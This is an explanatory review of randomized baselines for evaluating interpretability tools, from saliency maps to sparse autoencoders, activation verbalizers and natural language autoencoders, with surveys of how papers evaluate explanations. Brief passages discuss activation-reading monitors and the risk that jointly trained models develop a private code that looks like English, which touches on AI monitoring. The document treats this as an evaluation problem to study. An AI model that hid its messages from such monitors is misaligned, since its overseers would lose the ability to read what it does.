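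A related problem is that a single score means little without something to compare it with. If removing the highlighted pixels lowers the class score by 0.3, a reader cannot tell whether that is a lot. Researchers usually compare such a result with that of a random map. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes comparing it with the result of the inverse map, which reverses the pixels' order of importance. If removing pixels in the inverse order lowers the score by 0.25, the original map is hardly better than its inverse.

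The Quality Gap Estimate is a method available in the Quantus toolkit, and it works with many of the toolkit's metrics. It seems less suited to the parameter randomization test, because reversing the order of the pixels in both maps does not change their rank correlation.

### One requirement among several

In its chapter on explanations, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomization test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists the test in an online catalogue as one metric among many, along with variants that randomize the layers from the bottom up or average over noisy inputs. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, adopts the six groups from Quantus, so it also treats randomization as one of several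 things to evaluate.

Hedström and colleagues also advise against relying on one group of metrics. They point out that a map can be faithful but too complicated for its users, and that even a poor map may get a high localization score if the object fills most of the picture. The rankings from faithfulness metrics can also change when the experimenter replaces pixels with black instead of random values.

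All ten methods in the 2024 study pass the binary standard that Binder and colleagues proposed, because every method's maps changed to some degree. The standard therefore cannot help anyone choose between these common methods. Someone who needs to know why a network answered "cat" and not "dog" would learn more from randomizing only the upper layers, or from Random Logit, than from an average over the whole network.

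## Randomized baselines for sparse autoencoders and other tools that read model internals, 2023 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the usual score for how interpretable these directions are clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. But in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that on larger models, many SAEs for random models scored about as well as SAEs for trained ones.

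### How a sparse autoencoder works

At every layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, with each concept stored as its own direction and only a few active at a time.

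An SAE tries to recover these directions from the list $x$ in two steps:

$$z=f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ whose entries, called features, are nearly all zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies the directions of the active features by their strengths and adds them up to get $\hat{x}$, a copy of the original activation. Training minimizes the error in the copy plus a penalty on active features:

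$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit and keep only the strongest features, for example 32 per token.

The simplest measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. It does not measure whether the features mean anything to a person, so researchers also use auto-interpretability scores. A language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description of it. The score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where else the feature is active. In fuzzing, the version Heap and colleagues mainly used, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether these are the tokens that activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect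 score is 1.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
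| Re-randomized, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights from before training | From before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers every time a token appears |

The noise control is there to show that the scores can be low. In this control, "dog" gets a different vector each time it appears, so the model cannot detect that it is the same word.

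For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, write and test a description of each. On the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. A second scoring method, in which the language model picks out the passages that activate a feature, gave similar results. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control.

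The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. Heap's group suspects that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to describe.

The results held up when some of the autoencoders were trained on ten times as much text and when the number of features varied. One of these checks also gave another reason to doubt the auto-interpretability score. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an autoencoder with a tiny dictionary and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its scores hardly dropped. The score does respond to some defects, since it fell sharply in the later layers when the autoencoder had seen only 1 million tokens.

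### Features that respond to one token

Heap and colleagues expected the random models to produce simpler features, and measured this with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, measured over the passages that activate it most. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token, and $\log 4$, or about 1.39, for a feature whose activation is spread evenly over four tokens.

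Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models, and their features did not become more complex in later layers. One feature from layer 20 of a re-randomized model responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Another responds to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". By contrast, a feature from layer 8 of the trained model responds to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Trained models also have single-token features, such as one for "Security" in the first layer.

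The written descriptions can hide this difference. The language model described the "Stark" feature as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only this description would think the random network represented a fairly abstract concept.

The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. The control's features respond to many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions predict their activations poorly. The trained model differed in having a group of features with both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues present the measure as preliminary. It counts tokens rather than meanings, so a feature that responds to several spellings of one word would look more abstract than it is.

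### Structure that survives random weights

One defence of the autoencoders is that they may be describing random networks correctly. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few concepts $z$ with directions $D$, plus a little noise $\varepsilon$. If a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx=W(Dz+\varepsilon)=(WD)z+W\varepsilon$$

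The same few concepts are still active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that finds them is detecting real structure, but that structure comes from the text rather than the model's training. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs had similarly preserved information about the surrounding words.

Random networks may also add structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data built from sparse features, and Gaussian noise, through a small random network with a ReLU. Before this step, an SAE could encode the sparse data with few active features much more easily than the noise, but afterwards the difference was small. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of the two effects explains the results on Pythia.

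If this defence is right, the high score for the "Christian" feature is correct, since the feature exists and is easy to predict, but it isn't evidence that the model learned the concept. In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way an unusual word is.

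Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 saliency paper for the randomization check. They seem to have narrowed their claim over time. Later work cites an earlier version of their paper under the title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, while the current title is about metrics. They now recommend routine randomized baselines and say that their result does not mean SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models.

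### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers per activation, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

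- **Frozen decoder:** The features' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
- **Frozen encoder:** The weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

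The researchers used the soft-frozen version because ordinary training seemed to behave similarly. After 5 percent of the training steps, one autoencoder already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved.

Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, they used two other common tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can sort the reviews using that feature. Causal editing replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, this changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer about the language spoken there remains French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

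According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table shows averages over three training runs for one autoencoder design, with 160 active features per token.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
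|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. The frozen decoder does well on sparse probing but badly on causal editing, where an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder has the opposite pattern. Across two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

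### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so 0.8 keeps a direction close to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions is below 1 in $10^{315}$. But this is the chance that a direction could point exactly at the concept. It can also lean towards it. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows

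$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u$$

The final direction $d$ can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept the autoencoder has learned, about 29 times the typical value for random directions, which leaves plenty of room for learning. A stricter version with a minimum similarity of 0.95 is better evidence for the paper's argument, because the learned part can be at most 0.31 and the causal editing score was still 0.681.

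Which part of the autoencoder is frozen also matters for each measure. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn this, so its good scores on these tests are not very surprising. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and it lowered the scores. Only about 30 percent of features in the autoencoder with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

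That 30 percent is still surprisingly high for features with random triggers. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a human concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out for sparse probing. A few well-chosen examples of interpretable features are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and interpreting the gap on each measure separately, instead of giving a single pass or fail. They call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Adebayo and colleagues similarly declined to pass a verdict on existing methods in 2018. Korznikov and colleagues' title also echoes the 2018 paper, which they do not cite, although they cite Heap and colleagues, who cite it.

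### A test with known features

To find out whether a good copy means that the features are correct, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 of them were active in each sample. They gave the autoencoders the right number of features and the right level of sparsity, then looked for the learned direction $d_j$ closest to each true direction $f_i$:

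$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i)=\max_j\cos(f_i,d_j)$$

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every sample, recovered 99.9 percent of them.

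Some concepts are more common than others in real text, so the team also ran a version in which a few features were frequent and most were rare. In this version, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them frequent ones.

This experiment supports the paper's argument better than the frozen baselines do, because the true features are known. It shows that explained variance can be high even when most of the features are wrong, but not how many features an SAE gets wrong in a real language model, where concepts are not independent as they were here. TopK's success also did not carry over to Gemma's activations, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

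### Random model or random tool

Saliency methods such as the plain gradient have no trainable parameters of their own, so the 2018 checks could randomize only the model. A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so a high score may come from the text, from what the language model learned, or from what the autoencoder learned. Randomizing the language model and randomizing the autoencoder help separate different sources of the score.

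| | Random language model, trained autoencoder | Trained language model, partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Heap and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
| A high score means | The score does not require anything the language model learned | The score does not require the frozen part of the autoencoder to learn |
| A high score leaves open | Whether the autoencoder correctly describes structure that comes from the text | Whether the language model has learned meaningful concepts |

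If a trained language model gives similar activations to all sentences about deadlines, even a random feature may respond mostly to deadlines and score well. This would weaken the claim that the autoencoder discovered the concept, but it would be evidence that the language model represents it. Conversely, a trained autoencoder may find a clean feature for the token "Stark" in a random network. The autoencoder has then worked as intended, although the language model has learned nothing.

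Neither result shows that an SAE trained on a real model finds nothing. Researchers need a random model as the baseline to support a claim about what a model has learned, and a random autoencoder to support a claim that a new autoencoder finds better features. Hewitt and Liang had earlier raised the same problem for probes, using control tasks to measure how much a probe could learn by itself.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

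A very flexible tool can succeed on a random model by performing the computation itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm.

Their main language example is a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. To test it, a researcher takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the record, replaces it with the same part from another sentence, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

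The record may be spread over many numbers, so the researcher trains an alignment map $\phi$ that is supposed to gather it in one place. If $h$ is the activation for the original sentence and $s$ the one for the other sentence, the edited activation is

$$h_{\mathrm{new}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h),\phi(s))\big)$$

Most researchers allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues also tried non-linear ones, in the form of small reversible neural networks. The non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models, which cannot do the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress in training and came close to 100 percent only on the fully trained model.

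The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map fits the algorithm to the network. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the input from the activation and choose a replacement that leads to the desired answer. The proof does not guarantee that training on limited data will find such a map, which is why the experiments on random models matter.

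Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids this failure, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and some evidence suggests they do not always. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, for example, the subject's gender could appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural.

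### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the results on saliency maps, probes, SAEs and alignment maps as one statistical problem, and cites the 2018 paper, Heap and colleagues, and Sutter and colleagues. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the many comparisons involved.

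The paper turns the random model into a formal significance test. A researcher applies the same tool to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, and calculates

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the score on the trained network, $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$, and $\#$ counts the random networks that do at least as well. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

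In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The advantage over the random versions grew in later layers, so with only 1,000 sentences, the test may have missed a real difference. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes did significantly better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers.

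The paper does not conclude that the other layers contain no grammar. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, as in the defence of SAEs. The test therefore measures what the trained layers add. Other controls can test whether a single block of the network matters, by randomizing only that block, or when something was learned, by using a partly trained network.

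A tool can also pass the test and still give the wrong explanation. The paper's example is a network in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. Comparing the network with random ones cannot distinguish these explanations, but switching off one unit at a time can.

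### Do text descriptions come from the model?

Some newer tools translate activations directly into English. A second language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the target model and describes it or answers questions about it. This allows a new kind of error, because the verbalizer may already contain the answer and give it without using the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency the United States uses. The baseline was a language model given the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

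| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

A verbalizer can therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the target model beyond its input text. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as LIT on most questions.

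Li and colleagues then made the target model's knowledge differ from the verbalizer's. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other details, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the details fitted what someone might guess from the name, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people before training, LIT's accuracy on countries dropped to 3 percent. Its answers fitted the original details better, even though the target model had learned only the shuffled ones.

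This resembles the label randomization test of 2018, and it is the most convincing result in the paper, because the text contains the same clues in both versions. In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the facts about invented people to the verbalizer but not to the target model. LIT still answered 12 to 45 percent of the questions correctly, although a faithful translation of the activations would have contained none of the answers. This result is a little weaker because each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest scores could come from guessing.

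### Controls for natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool meant to make such descriptions checkable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns an activation into a short English text, and the other has to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who worked on the paper, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

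Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that this information goes beyond what is in the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how both models start by training on summaries of the text that came before the activation. A verbalizer could keep summarizing the input and still help the other model a good deal in reconstructing the activation. The same concern applies to Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations. Their training includes predicting the tokens before or after the activation, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

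*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses two controls for reconstruction scores. The first compares each reconstructed activation with activations from other inputs. If most of a model's activations point in roughly the same direction, a reconstruction will resemble all of them, so a high similarity to the correct one does little to show that it captures anything specific to that input. The second control gives the verbalizer's description to a separately trained reconstructor. This can reveal whether other models can use the description or only the one trained with the verbalizer, since two models trained together might develop a private code that looks like English.

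*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies a related check to a different tool, which ranks possible concepts by how well they fit an activation. The check keeps the list of concepts fixed, swaps in another activation, and tests whether the ranking changes.

These controls change the activation or the reader but leave the model's weights unchanged. A useful baseline would replace all the weights with random numbers and measure how accurately a natural language autoencoder can reconstruct activations that contain only information about the input text. The autoencoder would probably do better than chance, because random transformers preserve much of their input.

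*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) changes the weights in a more targeted way. It uses versions of a language model that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer, trained only on the original model, then describes their activations. Each original model has three versions with different secrets, and all three receive the same user message. If the descriptions of that message reveal the right secret for each version, the verbalizer must have got it from the activations. Descriptions of the model's replies are weaker evidence because the verbalizer could pick up hints from the text of the replies.

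## How explanations are evaluated in published work now

The most thorough count of how often papers use randomization checks covers 2014 to 2020. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched twelve major computer science conferences for papers with words such as "explainable" or "interpretability" in the title, and found 606. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and work on other subjects, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new way of explaining a model.

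Of those 312 papers, 33 percent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 percent and user studies in 22 percent, with some papers including both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, roughly 16 papers, tested the method with experts in the field it was meant for.

From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while user studies stayed at around 20 percent. Nauta and colleagues also cite an older review, in which only 21 percent of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Comparing the two reviews probably exaggerates the progress, because the older one covered decision support and recommender systems. Evaluation also varied widely by venue, with about half the papers at the more applied conferences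 having only anecdotal evidence, compared with 20 to 30 percent at the more theoretical ones.

### Twelve properties, unevenly tested

Nauta and colleagues argue that an explanation can be good in some respects and bad in others, so they sorted the tests they found under twelve properties:

| Property | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Reflects what the model computes |
| Completeness | Covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
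| Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs |
| Continuity | Stays similar for similar inputs |
| Contrastivity | Distinguishes the outcome from other possible outcomes |
| Covariate complexity | Uses concepts that people understand |
| Compactness | Is short |
| Composition | Has a clear format |
| Confidence | Indicates how certain the model or the explanation is |
| Context | Suits the needs of its user |
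| Coherence | Agrees with what people already know or believe |
| Controllability | Lets the user correct or influence it |

Nauta and colleagues place the parameter randomization test under correctness, another name for faithfulness. They also see it as a way to reject methods rather than confirm them, and advise repeating it with several sets of random weights because two maps can be similar by accident. They place the label randomization test under contrastivity, with tests that compare the maps for two classes.

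Their list of tests names the papers that used each one, so it is possible to count them:

| Test | Property | Papers (of 361) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expected explanation | Coherence | 62 |
| Removing or adding features step by step | Correctness | 31 |
| Artificial data with a known answer | Correctness | 18 |
| Comparing explanations for different classes | Contrastivity | 6 |
| Parameter randomization | Correctness | 5 |
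| Label randomization | Contrastivity | 3 |

Of the five papers with a parameter randomization test, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* and *When Explanations Lie* are studies of existing methods, so at most three ran the test on a method of their own, including *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. All three papers with a label test also ran the parameter test.

These numbers are a minimum. The title search missed papers that mention only "saliency" or "attribution", including the 2018 paper itself, and the test applies most directly to these papers. Nauta and colleagues also did not read appendices, which is where Teneggi and colleagues later put their randomization check. The comparison with pixel removal is not quite fair, because researchers could use that test throughout the period, while all five randomization papers date from 2019 or 2020. Still, a test that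 had become routine within two years would probably have appeared more often.

### Agreement with expectations

Coherence was one of the two properties researchers tested most often. They typically test it by comparing a heatmap with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object, or a written explanation with one written by a person. This comparison produces a number, but the number measures only how plausible the explanation is to people.

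A faithful map of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow, so it would get a low coherence score. A method that always highlights the main object gets a high score regardless of what the network does. Coherence is evidence of faithfulness only if the experimenter knows that the network relies on the expected feature, as in experiments with planted shortcuts.

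This makes the figure of 58 percent less impressive. Of the roughly 181 papers it represents, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. Part of the move to quantitative evaluation therefore replaced a viewer's impression with an overlap score without changing what was being evaluated.

The other property at the top of the list was output-completeness, the part of completeness that covers how well an explanation accounts for the model's output. In one test, researchers train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate a network and count how often the two agree. Nauta and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes present this agreement as correctness, although two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

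The number of metrics in a paper can also overstate how much testing it contains. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy methods (a random map, an edge filter and a blob in the middle of the picture). On ImageNet, two of the complexity metrics ranked all twelve almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 1.0 on two networks, so reporting both adds very little to reporting one.

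### Counts since 2020

The conference count stops at 2020, but researchers still rely on it. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger foundations in explainability research, cites the finding that one in three papers had only anecdotal evidence. Its checklist includes using several complementary tests of faithfulness instead of a single visualization.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted user studies in a much larger collection, 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a database search. They read the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and found that 128 of them, or 0.7 percent of the collection, had tested an explanation with people.

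The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, and Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers. They argue that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7 percent. This does not contradict the 22 percent that Nauta and colleagues found, which came from reading papers at selective conferences. Neither figure is much evidence of faithfulness, since people can find an unfaithful explanation clear, as when the eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly in 2020.

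The clearest recent count of randomization tests comes from *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of 55 studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on attention-based models. Most of these models combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. None of the studies used a randomization metric. The review suggests that the test is hard to set up for such models, because researchers must choose which part to randomize, how much of it, and how to measure the effect across different kinds of data.

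In 37 of the 55 studies, the evaluation was at least partly qualitative, such as a discussion of whether some heatmaps matched intuition or medical knowledge. The review lists 18 studies as testing faithfulness, but it counts word overlap between a generated explanation and a human-written one as a faithfulness test. Nauta and colleagues classify that measure as coherence, so fewer than 18 studies tested faithfulness by their definition.

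Reviews of medical research have similar findings. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of standardized evaluation frameworks among the key challenges for explainable AI in healthcare. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a May 2026 review of 14 studies, concludes that the field has moved beyond purely illustrative heatmaps but that rigorous validation is still uncommon.

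The most detailed of these reviews, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh et al., 2026), examined 61 studies. Of these, 27 evaluated explanations qualitatively, 12 relied on expert review and 8 evaluated them quantitatively. None of those 8 quantitative evaluations counted as a formal test of faithfulness. The review has no separate category for randomization tests.

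Its list of methods includes Grad-CAM for 36 of the 61 studies and never mentions guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, although four entries refer to "saliency maps" without specifying the method. This pattern is consistent with researchers having followed the 2018 findings, but hardly any of the studies tested faithfulness, and Grad-CAM's convenience would also explain the pattern.

Medical researchers sometimes run the randomization check. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, a 2026 study, includes a weight randomization test among its measures. More often, the evidence comes from clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also from 2026, reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, and 37 of the studies used attribution methods. The median number of clinicians per study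 was 10.

### How much goes back to the 2018 paper?

Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that visual appeal had often guided the design of saliency methods, and warned against relying on visual assessment alone. Papers that offer only pictures as evidence have since become less common, but there are at least four possible reasons for this besides the warning.

Earlier calls for rigour could also have encouraged user studies and metrics of every kind. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation: experts doing real tasks, lay people doing simplified tasks, and numerical measures that need no participants. Kim also co-wrote the 2018 paper on randomization checks, so the two papers are hardly independent influences.

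Nauta and colleagues note that researchers who use pixel-removal tests, which remove features step by step, often cite Samek and colleagues or the 2017 paper on DeepLIFT. The 31 papers with this test therefore mainly continue an older tradition rather than result from the randomization checks.

Software probably matters more for recent work. Quantus appeared in 2022, too late to explain a trend that ended in 2020, but it may explain why some later papers include a randomization score. The 2018 paper would still have influenced those papers indirectly, since Quantus's developers took the test from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks researchers to report at least one of the 2018 checks and recommends Quantus for measuring faithfulness and stability.

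Finally, the field grew, which raises the number of papers that use any given test. Growth can also change the percentages if a larger share of papers comes from conferences with stricter evaluation practices. Nauta and colleagues found that the number of papers on explainable AI jumped markedly in 2018. The 2018 paper cannot have caused that jump, because it was presented at NeurIPS in December. Papers that apply or evaluate existing methods without introducing a new one increased substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. The timing is consistent with the 2018 paper having an influence, but also with a maturing field that had more methods to compare.

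Comparing types of explanation would help separate these causes, because randomization checks suit heatmaps much better than human-readable decision rules. Suppose that after 2018 the share of papers with numerical tests rose by 15 percentage points for heatmaps and by 12 for decision rules. General causes, such as calls for rigour, could then explain about 12 points of the heatmap increase, leaving about 3 for causes specific to heatmaps. Those would include pixel removal as well as randomization, so the comparison would also require counting which tests the heatmap papers ran. The public dataset of Nauta and colleagues, which labels 312 papers by type of explanation, would be a good starting point, but the saliency papers that its title search missed would need to be added.

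Peer reviews and earlier drafts are more direct evidence of why a paper includes a randomization test. If a draft has no test and the published version adds one after a reviewer asks for it, the request is fairly clearly the cause. *When Explanations Lie* comes close to this case because it began with a reviewer's suggestion.

Citations are a poor substitute for such evidence. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2018 Paper* (2026) ranks the paper tenth among those from that year's conference, but a researcher can cite it as a general warning and still judge new heatmaps by eye. Suh and colleagues found eleven papers that cited a 2017 article criticising the lack of tests with people. Six of the eleven (55 percent) ran such a test, compared with 54 percent of all the relevant papers they read. Eleven papers are weak evidence, but they give no sign that papers citing the criticism were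 noticeably more likely to test with people.

Running the test is better evidence of influence, but it may not affect what the researchers conclude. In *XRelevanceCAM*, for example, it only confirmed the new method. Fewer papers document a change of mind, though *When Explanations Lie* and *Hidden Monotonicity* both report failures. Published papers probably understate how often the test changes researchers' minds, because a researcher whose new method fails may abandon it and publish nothing.
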